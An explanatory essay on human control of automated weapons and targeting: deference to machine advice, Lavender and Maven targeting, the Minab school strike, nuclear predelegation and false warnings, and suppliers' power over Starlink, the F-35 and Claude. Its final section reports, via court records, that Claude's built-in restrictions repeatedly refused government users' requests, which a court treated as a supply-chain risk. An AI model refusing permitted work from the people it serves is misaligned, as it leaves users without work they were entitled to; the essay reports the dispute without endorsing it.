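Random advice contains no information, so deferring to it can only reduce the accuracy of someone who does better than chance. If a person is right 70 percent of the time, the robot disagrees in half of all cases, and the person gives way in two-thirds of those, their accuracy falls to 57 percent. Real targeting software is much better than random, so deferring to it will often improve decisions. But the experiments show that people can abandon a sound judgement when a machine disagrees, even when no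 incoming missile limits their time to decide.

Kahn and colleagues cite a driving study that suggests one way such trust develops. Drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems, which could be less capable. The Army may have done something similar when it let Patriot's apparent success against Scuds shape its trust in how the system classified everything else.

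### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

A missile battery presents its operator with a few tracks at a time, while software that searches intelligence records can propose thousands of targets. Staff may have hours or days to examine each of these targets, but Israel's use of two such systems in Gaza shows that an approval might take very little of that time. Lavender reportedly marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel, known in Hebrew as Habsora, proposes buildings and other structures as targets.

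The most serious claims come from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a list of up to 37,000 people, an error rate of about 10 percent and approvals that took about 20 seconds. According to the investigation, officers used that time mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected this account. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, the military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the investigation's figures baseless. The IDF says its rules require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and confirm that it is lawful. Those rules don't show how analysts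 applied them. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites press investigations that found too little checking of AI-recommended targets, partly because analysts were under great pressure to approve them quickly.

If the figures from the +972 investigation are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and approving the whole list at 20 seconds a person would have taken 206 hours. Checking that each target was male would have caught any women on the list but no civilian men, even if reviewers had spent ten times as long on it. What reviewers check therefore matters more than the disputed number of seconds they spend.

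The Cove argues that armies can act before the dispute over figures is settled, because any force that uses such lists needs a written procedure for approving them. It suggests questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Asking this is a better safeguard than requiring a minimum number of seconds for review, but it works only if somebody has collected such evidence. If analysts can see only the records the software has already searched, they are largely repeating its work.

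### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition programs draw boxes around possible targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can check the labels, select a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons available to attack it and order the strike, all in the same program. The system influences which objects a user looks at first and how much work it takes to get from looking to striking, so it can change what approval involves without attacking anything by itself.

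American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds on average. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. These figures count strikes, not the targets the software proposed. They also don't show how long anyone spent on each target, since staff can review targets in parallel and prepare fixed ones long before a war.

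Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He said AI could do work in seconds that used to take hours or days, but did not name the systems involved. In April he told reporters that humans were always in the loop, according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* in The Morung Express. He did not say in either statement what those people checked or how often they rejected a proposed target.

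Many people help prepare a planned strike. Defense One (2026) describes intelligence staff who build a database of possible targets and a list of places to avoid, such as schools. Others match targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Each can approve a different part of the strike while relying on someone else to have identified the target correctly. For example, a lawyer can correctly advise that a military headquarters is a lawful target even if the building stopped being a headquarters years ago.

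There is a good argument that software can speed up this work without making it less careful. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon programme that produced Maven, said that before such tools, staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering information and 3 percent analysing it. Cukor is defending his own programme and the percentages are rough, but on those figures, ten hours of work on a target included 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, staff could handle 33 times as many targets and still spend 18 minutes analysing each one.

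Maven's effect on human approval depends on how commanders use the time it saves. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army headquarters with about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. But a force that both cuts its staff and raises its number of targets can use up all the time saved. Analysts who gather information by hand may also notice contradictions that they would miss in a finished summary.

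The quality of the software's suggestions also matters. The Brennan Center reports that in 2024 Maven's programs correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then. The Brennan Center also says the Pentagon was reportedly using AI in Iran to help assess whether strikes were legal. If so, the same system could propose a target and support the legal case for attacking it, which would leave the reviewer with less independent evidence.

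Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people using them might have been unable to keep up. Critics made a similar argument at a September hearing in Washington, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). There is also little sign so far that AI targeting protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early American use of military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the technology arrived, though that alone doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

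### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early press reports gave higher death tolls. Turse (2026) reported in March, in *Pentagon Report*, that an initial Pentagon finding attributed the strike to an American "targeting error".

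The United States then opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), but by late October the Pentagon had not published the results, so it is still unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. His personal assessment doesn't address what that person knew.

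*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts for the strike, while critics were quick to blame AI. These sources said the site, inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, had probably been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share information properly.

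Even if people put the school on the list, software may have affected how soon the site came up for attack and how many other targets the reviewers had to check that day. The people who spoke to Albergotti may also have wanted to protect the AI programme. But both accounts describe out-of-date records, which could mislead a person or a program equally.

Lack of time was probably not the main problem in Minab. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, while a Patriot crew may have less than a minute. Satellite images showed that the school had new walls and its own entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the file. Computer vision could have made the comparison and might have caught the mistake, but reviewers normally request that check only after noticing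 something unusual themselves.

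## Nuclear release codes, advance permission and automatic retaliation

A nuclear missile fired by mistake could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall it. The governments that own such missiles therefore want them to be very hard to fire. They also want enemies to believe the missiles will work, even after a surprise attack on the people who give the orders.

Narang (2020) explains that states need nuclear weapons to be usable whenever they want them and never used otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Specialists call measures that keep the weapons usable positive control, and measures that prevent unwanted use negative control. A lock helps prevent unauthorised use, but its code can be lost in an attack. Advance permission to fire helps guarantee retaliation, but it lets more people start a war.

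The crews of American land-based missiles illustrate the conflict. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews must turn their keys to launch, according to *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025). Suppose, to use invented probabilities, that each crew has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack and receiving a genuine order, and a one in 1,000 chance of turning its keys without such an order.

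| Crews that must turn their keys | Chance that a genuine order fails | Chance of a launch without an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.000001% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | Almost zero |

Each extra vote required makes a wrongful launch less likely, but it also makes a valid order more likely to fail. The model assumes that the crews make mistakes independently. If they all received the same convincing false order, requiring more votes would help very little.

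Short warning times make the conflict worse. In the late 1940s the US Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, which left plenty of time to fetch bombs from storage. By 1957 it planned on two hours. A force that has to fire within minutes must keep its weapons assembled, with people ready to use them. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

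### Custody, crews, locks and second keys

The first American safeguard was physical custody. A 1946 law gave the weapons to a civilian commission, which handed them to the armed forces only when the president directed it. Harry Truman said in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. Civilian custody therefore protected only the bombs still in storage, where they were little use against a surprise attack. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), officials defended civilian custody rigidly at first, then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as the Soviet threat grew.

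The two-person rule prevents one disturbed or disloyal officer from launching alone. Launching from an American submarine reportedly takes four people. The rule fails if the crew members conspire or if a false order deceives them all. Crews also have limited power to stop a launch by refusing, because two of a squadron's five crews could fire the missiles even if the other three refused.

A coded lock, or permissive action link, keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. It stops both thieves and crews who don't have the code. Similar devices lock missiles. The president doesn't carry the unlocking codes, only a card known as the "biscuit" that proves the president's identity to a command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon. The command centre then sends the crews an order containing the codes, so it has much of the practical control over a launch, although the president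 has the authority to order one.

A lock can block an authorised launch or fail to prevent an unauthorised one. Crews can't fire if an attack destroys every headquarters that holds the codes, and a code that everyone knows offers no protection. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years, which the Air Force denied. American submarine crews kept the physical ability to launch without an outside code until 1997, according to Knight-Boyle. The president's authority did not change that year, but before then only procedures and the crew's discipline prevented an unauthorised launch.

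Dual-key arrangements split control between two countries. Britain operated American Thor missiles from 1959 to 1963. A British officer held the key to launch the missile, and an American officer held the key to arm the warhead. Each government had a veto as long as its officer kept the key. Members of Congress who visited NATO bases in 1960 found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. Their alarm helped persuade Washington to install coded locks.

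An ally that is promised consultation has less power than one that holds a key. American and British leaders agreed in 1952 that using bases in Britain would be a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". In 1962 both governments told their NATO allies they would consult them "if time permits". Under these conditions, allies could lose their say in the response to a sudden attack, which was what the weapons were on alert for.

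### Eisenhower's advance permission

In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of MIT, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament of American air defence. A nuclear blast could destroy a bomber even if the missile missed by some distance. The panel also wanted the armed forces to have advance authority to use the warheads, because a bomber attack might leave no time to ask the president. Dwight Eisenhower gave that authority in April 1956. By 1961, air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

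The government publicised the weapons but meant to keep the permission secret. General Partridge, who had overseen the dispute about control of the Army's Nike batteries, revealed it in a 1957 magazine interview. He said he would not have to wire Washington before firing, though he would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

Eisenhower approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in 1959. These went to a few top commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Each could act without the president only when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the president", according to a 1959 memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. A 1964 White House summary, later published by the National Security Archive, shows that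 the permission depended on the attack.

| Attack | Duty to contact the president first | What commanders could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or a submarine about to fire at the United States | None | The bombers or submarine |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Make every effort consistent with preserving the command | Soviet territory |
| Major Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Make every effort consistent with preserving the command | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |

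Eisenhower tried to keep these powers narrow. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) includes records of him objecting that delegation to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor.

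However, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces abroad. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed that a lack of suitable equipment could undermine a limit on advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered air defences around Florida to use only conventional warheads unless events elsewhere indicated a wider attack. General Gerhart, who led the joint air defence command, pointed out that most Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads. An Army check found that 34 sites had two each. The order could work in Florida because the battalion on its way there had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles. A nationwide order would have left most batteries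 with almost no missiles they could use.

John F. Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war. Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964 but denied during that year's election campaign that any such authority existed. By 1968 the standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that the orders applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible.

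Johnson changed the orders that October. The new orders allowed commanders to limit their response to the country responsible and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, called the old plan "dangerous." Under that plan, people would have carried out the retaliation, but their orders left them so little to decide that it was nearly automatic.

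Knight-Boyle writes that the last formal advance permission to use nuclear weapons appears to have ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made it easier to reach the president. But Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether some form of advance permission survived, and much of the evidence remains classified.

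### Safeguard

Safeguard, the missile defence system whose firing logic later influenced Patriot, separated the president's permission from the choice of individual shots. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads. Once the president authorised their use, officers at the air defence headquarters in Colorado entered a coded message called the Nuclear Employment Authority through special equipment. *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, a technical description of the system, says the message reached the computer through its own hardware entry point, which distinguished it from ordinary commands.

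While the computers ran the battle, officers could still stop an attack on one target, block the use of nuclear warheads altogether or order the long-range interceptors to hold fire. The president's approval thus allowed many shots, and the commander could veto each one if there was time. A warhead from an intercontinental missile travels at roughly 7 km a second, so it covers 100 km in about 14 seconds.

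This arrangement resembles an Aegis doctrine statement, except that the person who gave permission was far from the console. The president could permit a nuclear defence without knowing which objects the interceptors would attack, while the commander, who could see individual targets, could not give that permission. Safeguard's warheads were meant to destroy incoming missiles, so firing at a false track would probably have done much less harm than a retaliatory strike on a city, but it could still have caused a nuclear explosion high above friendly territory.

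### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing before the enemy's missiles land, so that land-based missiles are not destroyed in their silos. The president has to act on evidence from sensors, because nothing has exploded yet.

American satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once. Ground radars may confirm it about ten minutes later, using a different physical signal. Officers assess the warning and bring the president into a conference. After the president gives an order, the command centre takes about a minute to send it, and crews can launch land-based missiles two minutes after receiving it.

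If an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, waiting for radar to confirm the attack and then sending and carrying out the launch order takes 13 minutes. The other 17 must cover the assessment, the conference, the president's decision and the time the missiles being launched need to get clear of their silos. Experts cited by Knight-Boyle estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. If a missile fired from a nearby submarine took 15 minutes, the same steps would leave two minutes for everything else, and the president might have to decide before radar had confirmed the attack.

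The deadline applies mainly to missiles in silos. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate later, and a president can choose to wait. Launch on warning saves the part of the force that is easiest to destroy, but leaves less time to check the evidence. This is harder to justify for a country with enough missiles at sea to retaliate.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, to prepare for the possible loss of its leaders. The system went into service in 1985. Its best-established feature is a set of command rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and can broadcast launch orders to missiles across the country if the ordinary communication links fail. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

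Its degree of automation is less certain. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who worked on it, said a crew in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets if leaders had given advance permission, communications with the military high command had failed and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. He said Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. Outsiders can't fully check his account, and it can't show how Russia has changed the system since.

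If Yarynich's account is right, Perimeter combined automatic sensors and communications with advance permission for a small crew to launch. Its conditions were stricter in one respect than Johnson's orders before October 1968, because they required evidence of nuclear explosions. Yarynich also thought the system could make a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to act on a doubtful warning. That benefit depends on the sensors and on whether a crew in a sealed bunker can distinguish the leaders' deaths from a communications failure.

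### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American military headquarters showed what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack, because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, found no sign of missiles and dismissed the warning within minutes.

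On 3 June 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a few incoming missiles, then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed erratically, staff at different headquarters disagreed about what they were seeing, and the sensors had detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later, and investigators traced it to a failed 46-cent computer chip.

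In both cases people corrected the computers by going back to the original evidence. Having two kinds of sensor is normally a strong protection against false alarms. If satellites and radars each independently produced one ten-minute false alarm a year, the two would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. But the errors of 1979 and 1980 arose in the equipment that processed and displayed the sensors' data, which could show an attack that neither kind of sensor had detected.

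On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, apparently because it mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles from the United States would not have risen above the radars' horizon. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, nevertheless reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and that he did not trust the new system.

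Petrov used knowledge that the computer lacked, but he was also guessing. He said afterwards that he had not been certain, and that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. The alarm came less than a month after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very tense. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors could have waited for radar, so he cannot be credited with preventing a war by himself. But a different officer might have left them with a much harder decision.

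Luck helped in the American cases too. The errors were easy to disprove, and neither came during a direct military confrontation with the Soviet Union. A more consistent false warning during a crisis might have lasted long enough to reach the president. The human response was also risky, because Soviet observers might have taken the aircraft and the running bomber engines as preparations for an attack.

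### Promises of human control

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. It made a similar commitment jointly with Britain and France that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their wording is narrower because it doesn't mention the information that leads to the decision.

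These are political statements, and no treaty enforces them. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in November 2026, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published that month, found that governments had still made no formal commitments to renounce letting AI make launch decisions. The review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty had ended in May without an agreed document. At a UN conference on 4 December, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

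Even a binding promise about the launch decision would leave much of the process open to automation. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present the information. Better software might catch an error like the one in 1980, but it might also give a president one confident assessment instead of the conflicting displays that made officers suspicious that year.

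A president in a crisis would normally choose from attack options that military staff had prepared. After Jimmy Carter complained that the book of options was too complicated, planners simplified it, and a former military aide compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". If software selected the targets behind each option, the president would still make the launch decision, so the promise would be kept. But nobody could check hundreds of targets in ten minutes, so a mistake like the one in Minab could go unnoticed even with the decision fully under human control.

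The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One such safeguard, suggested by the 1979 alarm, would be to ensure that officers can always question the satellite and radar sites without going through the software that combines their reports.

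## What suppliers can permit, refuse or switch off

Under the dual-key arrangement for Thor missiles, the country that supplied the weapon kept a physical veto over its use. Few suppliers have such a veto today, but many sell products that stop working or gradually deteriorate without their continued help. So a government can have full authority over a weapon and still need a company or an ally to keep it usable.

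### What a supplier keeps after delivery

If a customer breaks a contract clause that forbids some use, the supplier can sue, end the contract or refuse the next order. These remedies come after the breach, so they can't stop a soldier who is already breaking the clause.

Other arrangements let the supplier stop or weaken use in practice, whatever the contract allows. The strongest is hosting the product on the supplier's own servers or network, which lets the supplier cut off the customer in seconds. Suppliers can use monitoring to learn when to invoke the contract or close the account, though monitoring alone does not stop use. Developers can also build software to refuse certain tasks, even when nobody is watching.

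| Means | What it gives the supplier | If the customer runs the software on its own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | A right to object, sue or leave | The right remains, but the supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Hosting | The ability to stop use at once | The supplier loses it |
| Usage monitoring | Knowledge of what the customer is doing | The supplier loses it unless the customer sends records back |
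| Built-in refusals | The ability to block particular tasks | They remain until the customer retrains or replaces the software |
| Updates | The ability to change or withhold the next version | The customer can keep the old version, which goes out of date |
| Spare parts | The ability to ground equipment over months | No change |
| Data files | The ability to let target recognition go out of date | The supplier loses it only if the customer can write its own files |

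A customer that runs the software on its own systems is therefore protected from a sudden cutoff, but not from limits already in the product or from its slow decline. The customer also may not have the ability or the right to alter its copy. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI in August 2025, and within five months it was in a dispute with one of its main AI suppliers, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

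### Starlink and the Crimean coast

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukrainian troops hold the terminals, but SpaceX runs the satellites and decides where a terminal can connect.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and steered them through Starlink. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Coverage near Crimea was already off, and Musk refused when Ukrainian officials asked him to turn it on. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and later that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without the government's approval. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had the coverage switched off during the attack. Isaacson corrected this within days of publication, but many people still repeat it.

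SpaceX may have cut off Ukrainian troops. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian advance. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

Refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than withdrawing one that troops already rely on, although either decision leaves a drone boat adrift without a signal. The Pentagon did not have its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine until 2023, so it had little contractual say over where the service worked before then. The contract gave the Pentagon a right to complain about coverage, but SpaceX still operated the network.

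SpaceX could refuse service near Crimea because it controls access to its network, and it has since used that control to help Ukraine. In February 2026 it worked with the Ukrainian defence ministry to block terminals that were not on an approved list, which quickly cut off many that Russian units had obtained.

### The F-35 and its data files

More than a dozen American allies fly or have ordered the F-35 stealth fighter. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, European politicians began to ask whether Washington could disable their jets remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that there is no kill switch, and nobody has publicly produced evidence of one.

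The allies still depend on the United States. The F-35 identifies threats by comparing what its sensors detect with mission data files, which describe the radars and other emitters it may meet in a given region. Specialists produce most of these files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jets also need American software updates and parts from a shared global pool. An F-35 cut off from all of this could still take off the next day, but as its mission data became outdated, its pilot would gradually know less about what was on the ground.

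Suppose, using invented figures, that an enemy changes 2 percent of its radar signals every month. After a year without new files, about 21 percent of the library would be out of date. Suppose also that each month 5 percent of the jets still flying need a part that only the United States can supply. A fleet of 60 would shrink to about 32 in a year, though mechanics could slow the decline by using stockpiles or taking parts from grounded aircraft. A Starlink cutoff takes effect during the attack, whereas an ally of the United States that lost these files and parts would have time to negotiate or to finish a short war.

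Allies also differ in how much they depend on the United States. Israel has installed some of its own electronic equipment and does more of its own maintenance. Britain and Australia have staff who program data for their jets, but their laboratory is also at Eglin. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, but the American government controls exports and much of the support, so a cutoff would probably be a foreign policy decision by a government elected by Americans, not by the ally's voters.

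### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms and shifted to what the company could physically do. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August, gives the fullest public chronology.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which it received through Anthropic's partner companies. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. There is no record of the Pentagon objecting to these terms when it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, or when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million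 in July 2025.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, and the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made this a general policy when he ordered officials in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

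Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that it was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had also told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander who had to make that call would see it as asking for permission.

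Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He would be treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential in the second. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

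At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth published a post barring any company doing business with the American military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Michael did not sign the written justification, a four-page memorandum, until 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

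Michael's memorandum also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations, apparently a reference to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin found that the government had identified no action by Anthropic to stop anything, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the use. Some retellings nonetheless claim that Anthropic tried to stop the raid.

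### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It published part of the contract, which allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but forbids using them to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language in March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

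OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed it. OpenAI's clause prohibits only what some other rule already restricts. One of those rules is the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can rewrite. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so OpenAI's clause may restrict very little.

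OpenAI argued that its safeguards lay in providing the models only through the cloud, keeping its own safety software running and having its own cleared staff involved. Cloud delivery rules out some autonomous weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model on a distant server, but a headquarters could still use the model to choose targets for those weapons. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though OpenAI had just taken his company's customer.

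| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual right to object to a lawful use | Yes, for two uses | Almost none |
| Practical ability to intervene after delivery | None, on the evidence before Lin | Some, through hosting and its own safety software |

OpenAI thus kept more of its practical ability to interfere than of its right to object, most of which it gave up. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed and Techdirt quoted.

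### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. A ruling on one designation did not settle the other.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
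| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2-1, 25 September |
| Reason the court found for the government's action | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In California, Lin had suspended the government's measures in March. Her August ruling found that they were unconstitutional retaliation for speech, that Anthropic had received no proper chance to respond, and that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but held that it could not punish a critic by ordering other companies to shun it.

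Much of the ruling depended on how Claude works. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave sworn evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what the Pentagon types. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before they install it. The government offered no contrary evidence. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it no longer trusted the company.

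The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to pause the designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchasing in wartime. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about a real-time kill switch. "They still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

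Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (September 2026) holds that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the court noted that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

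The majority gave the statute's verbs their plainest meanings. It read "manipulate" as arranging or controlling skilfully and "deny" as declining to allow, neither of which requires bad intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, opposes the ruling, but its account of this reasoning matches other reports. Under the majority's reading, a company that openly limits what its product will do can be a supply-chain risk in the same sense as a foreign spy agency that sabotages the product.

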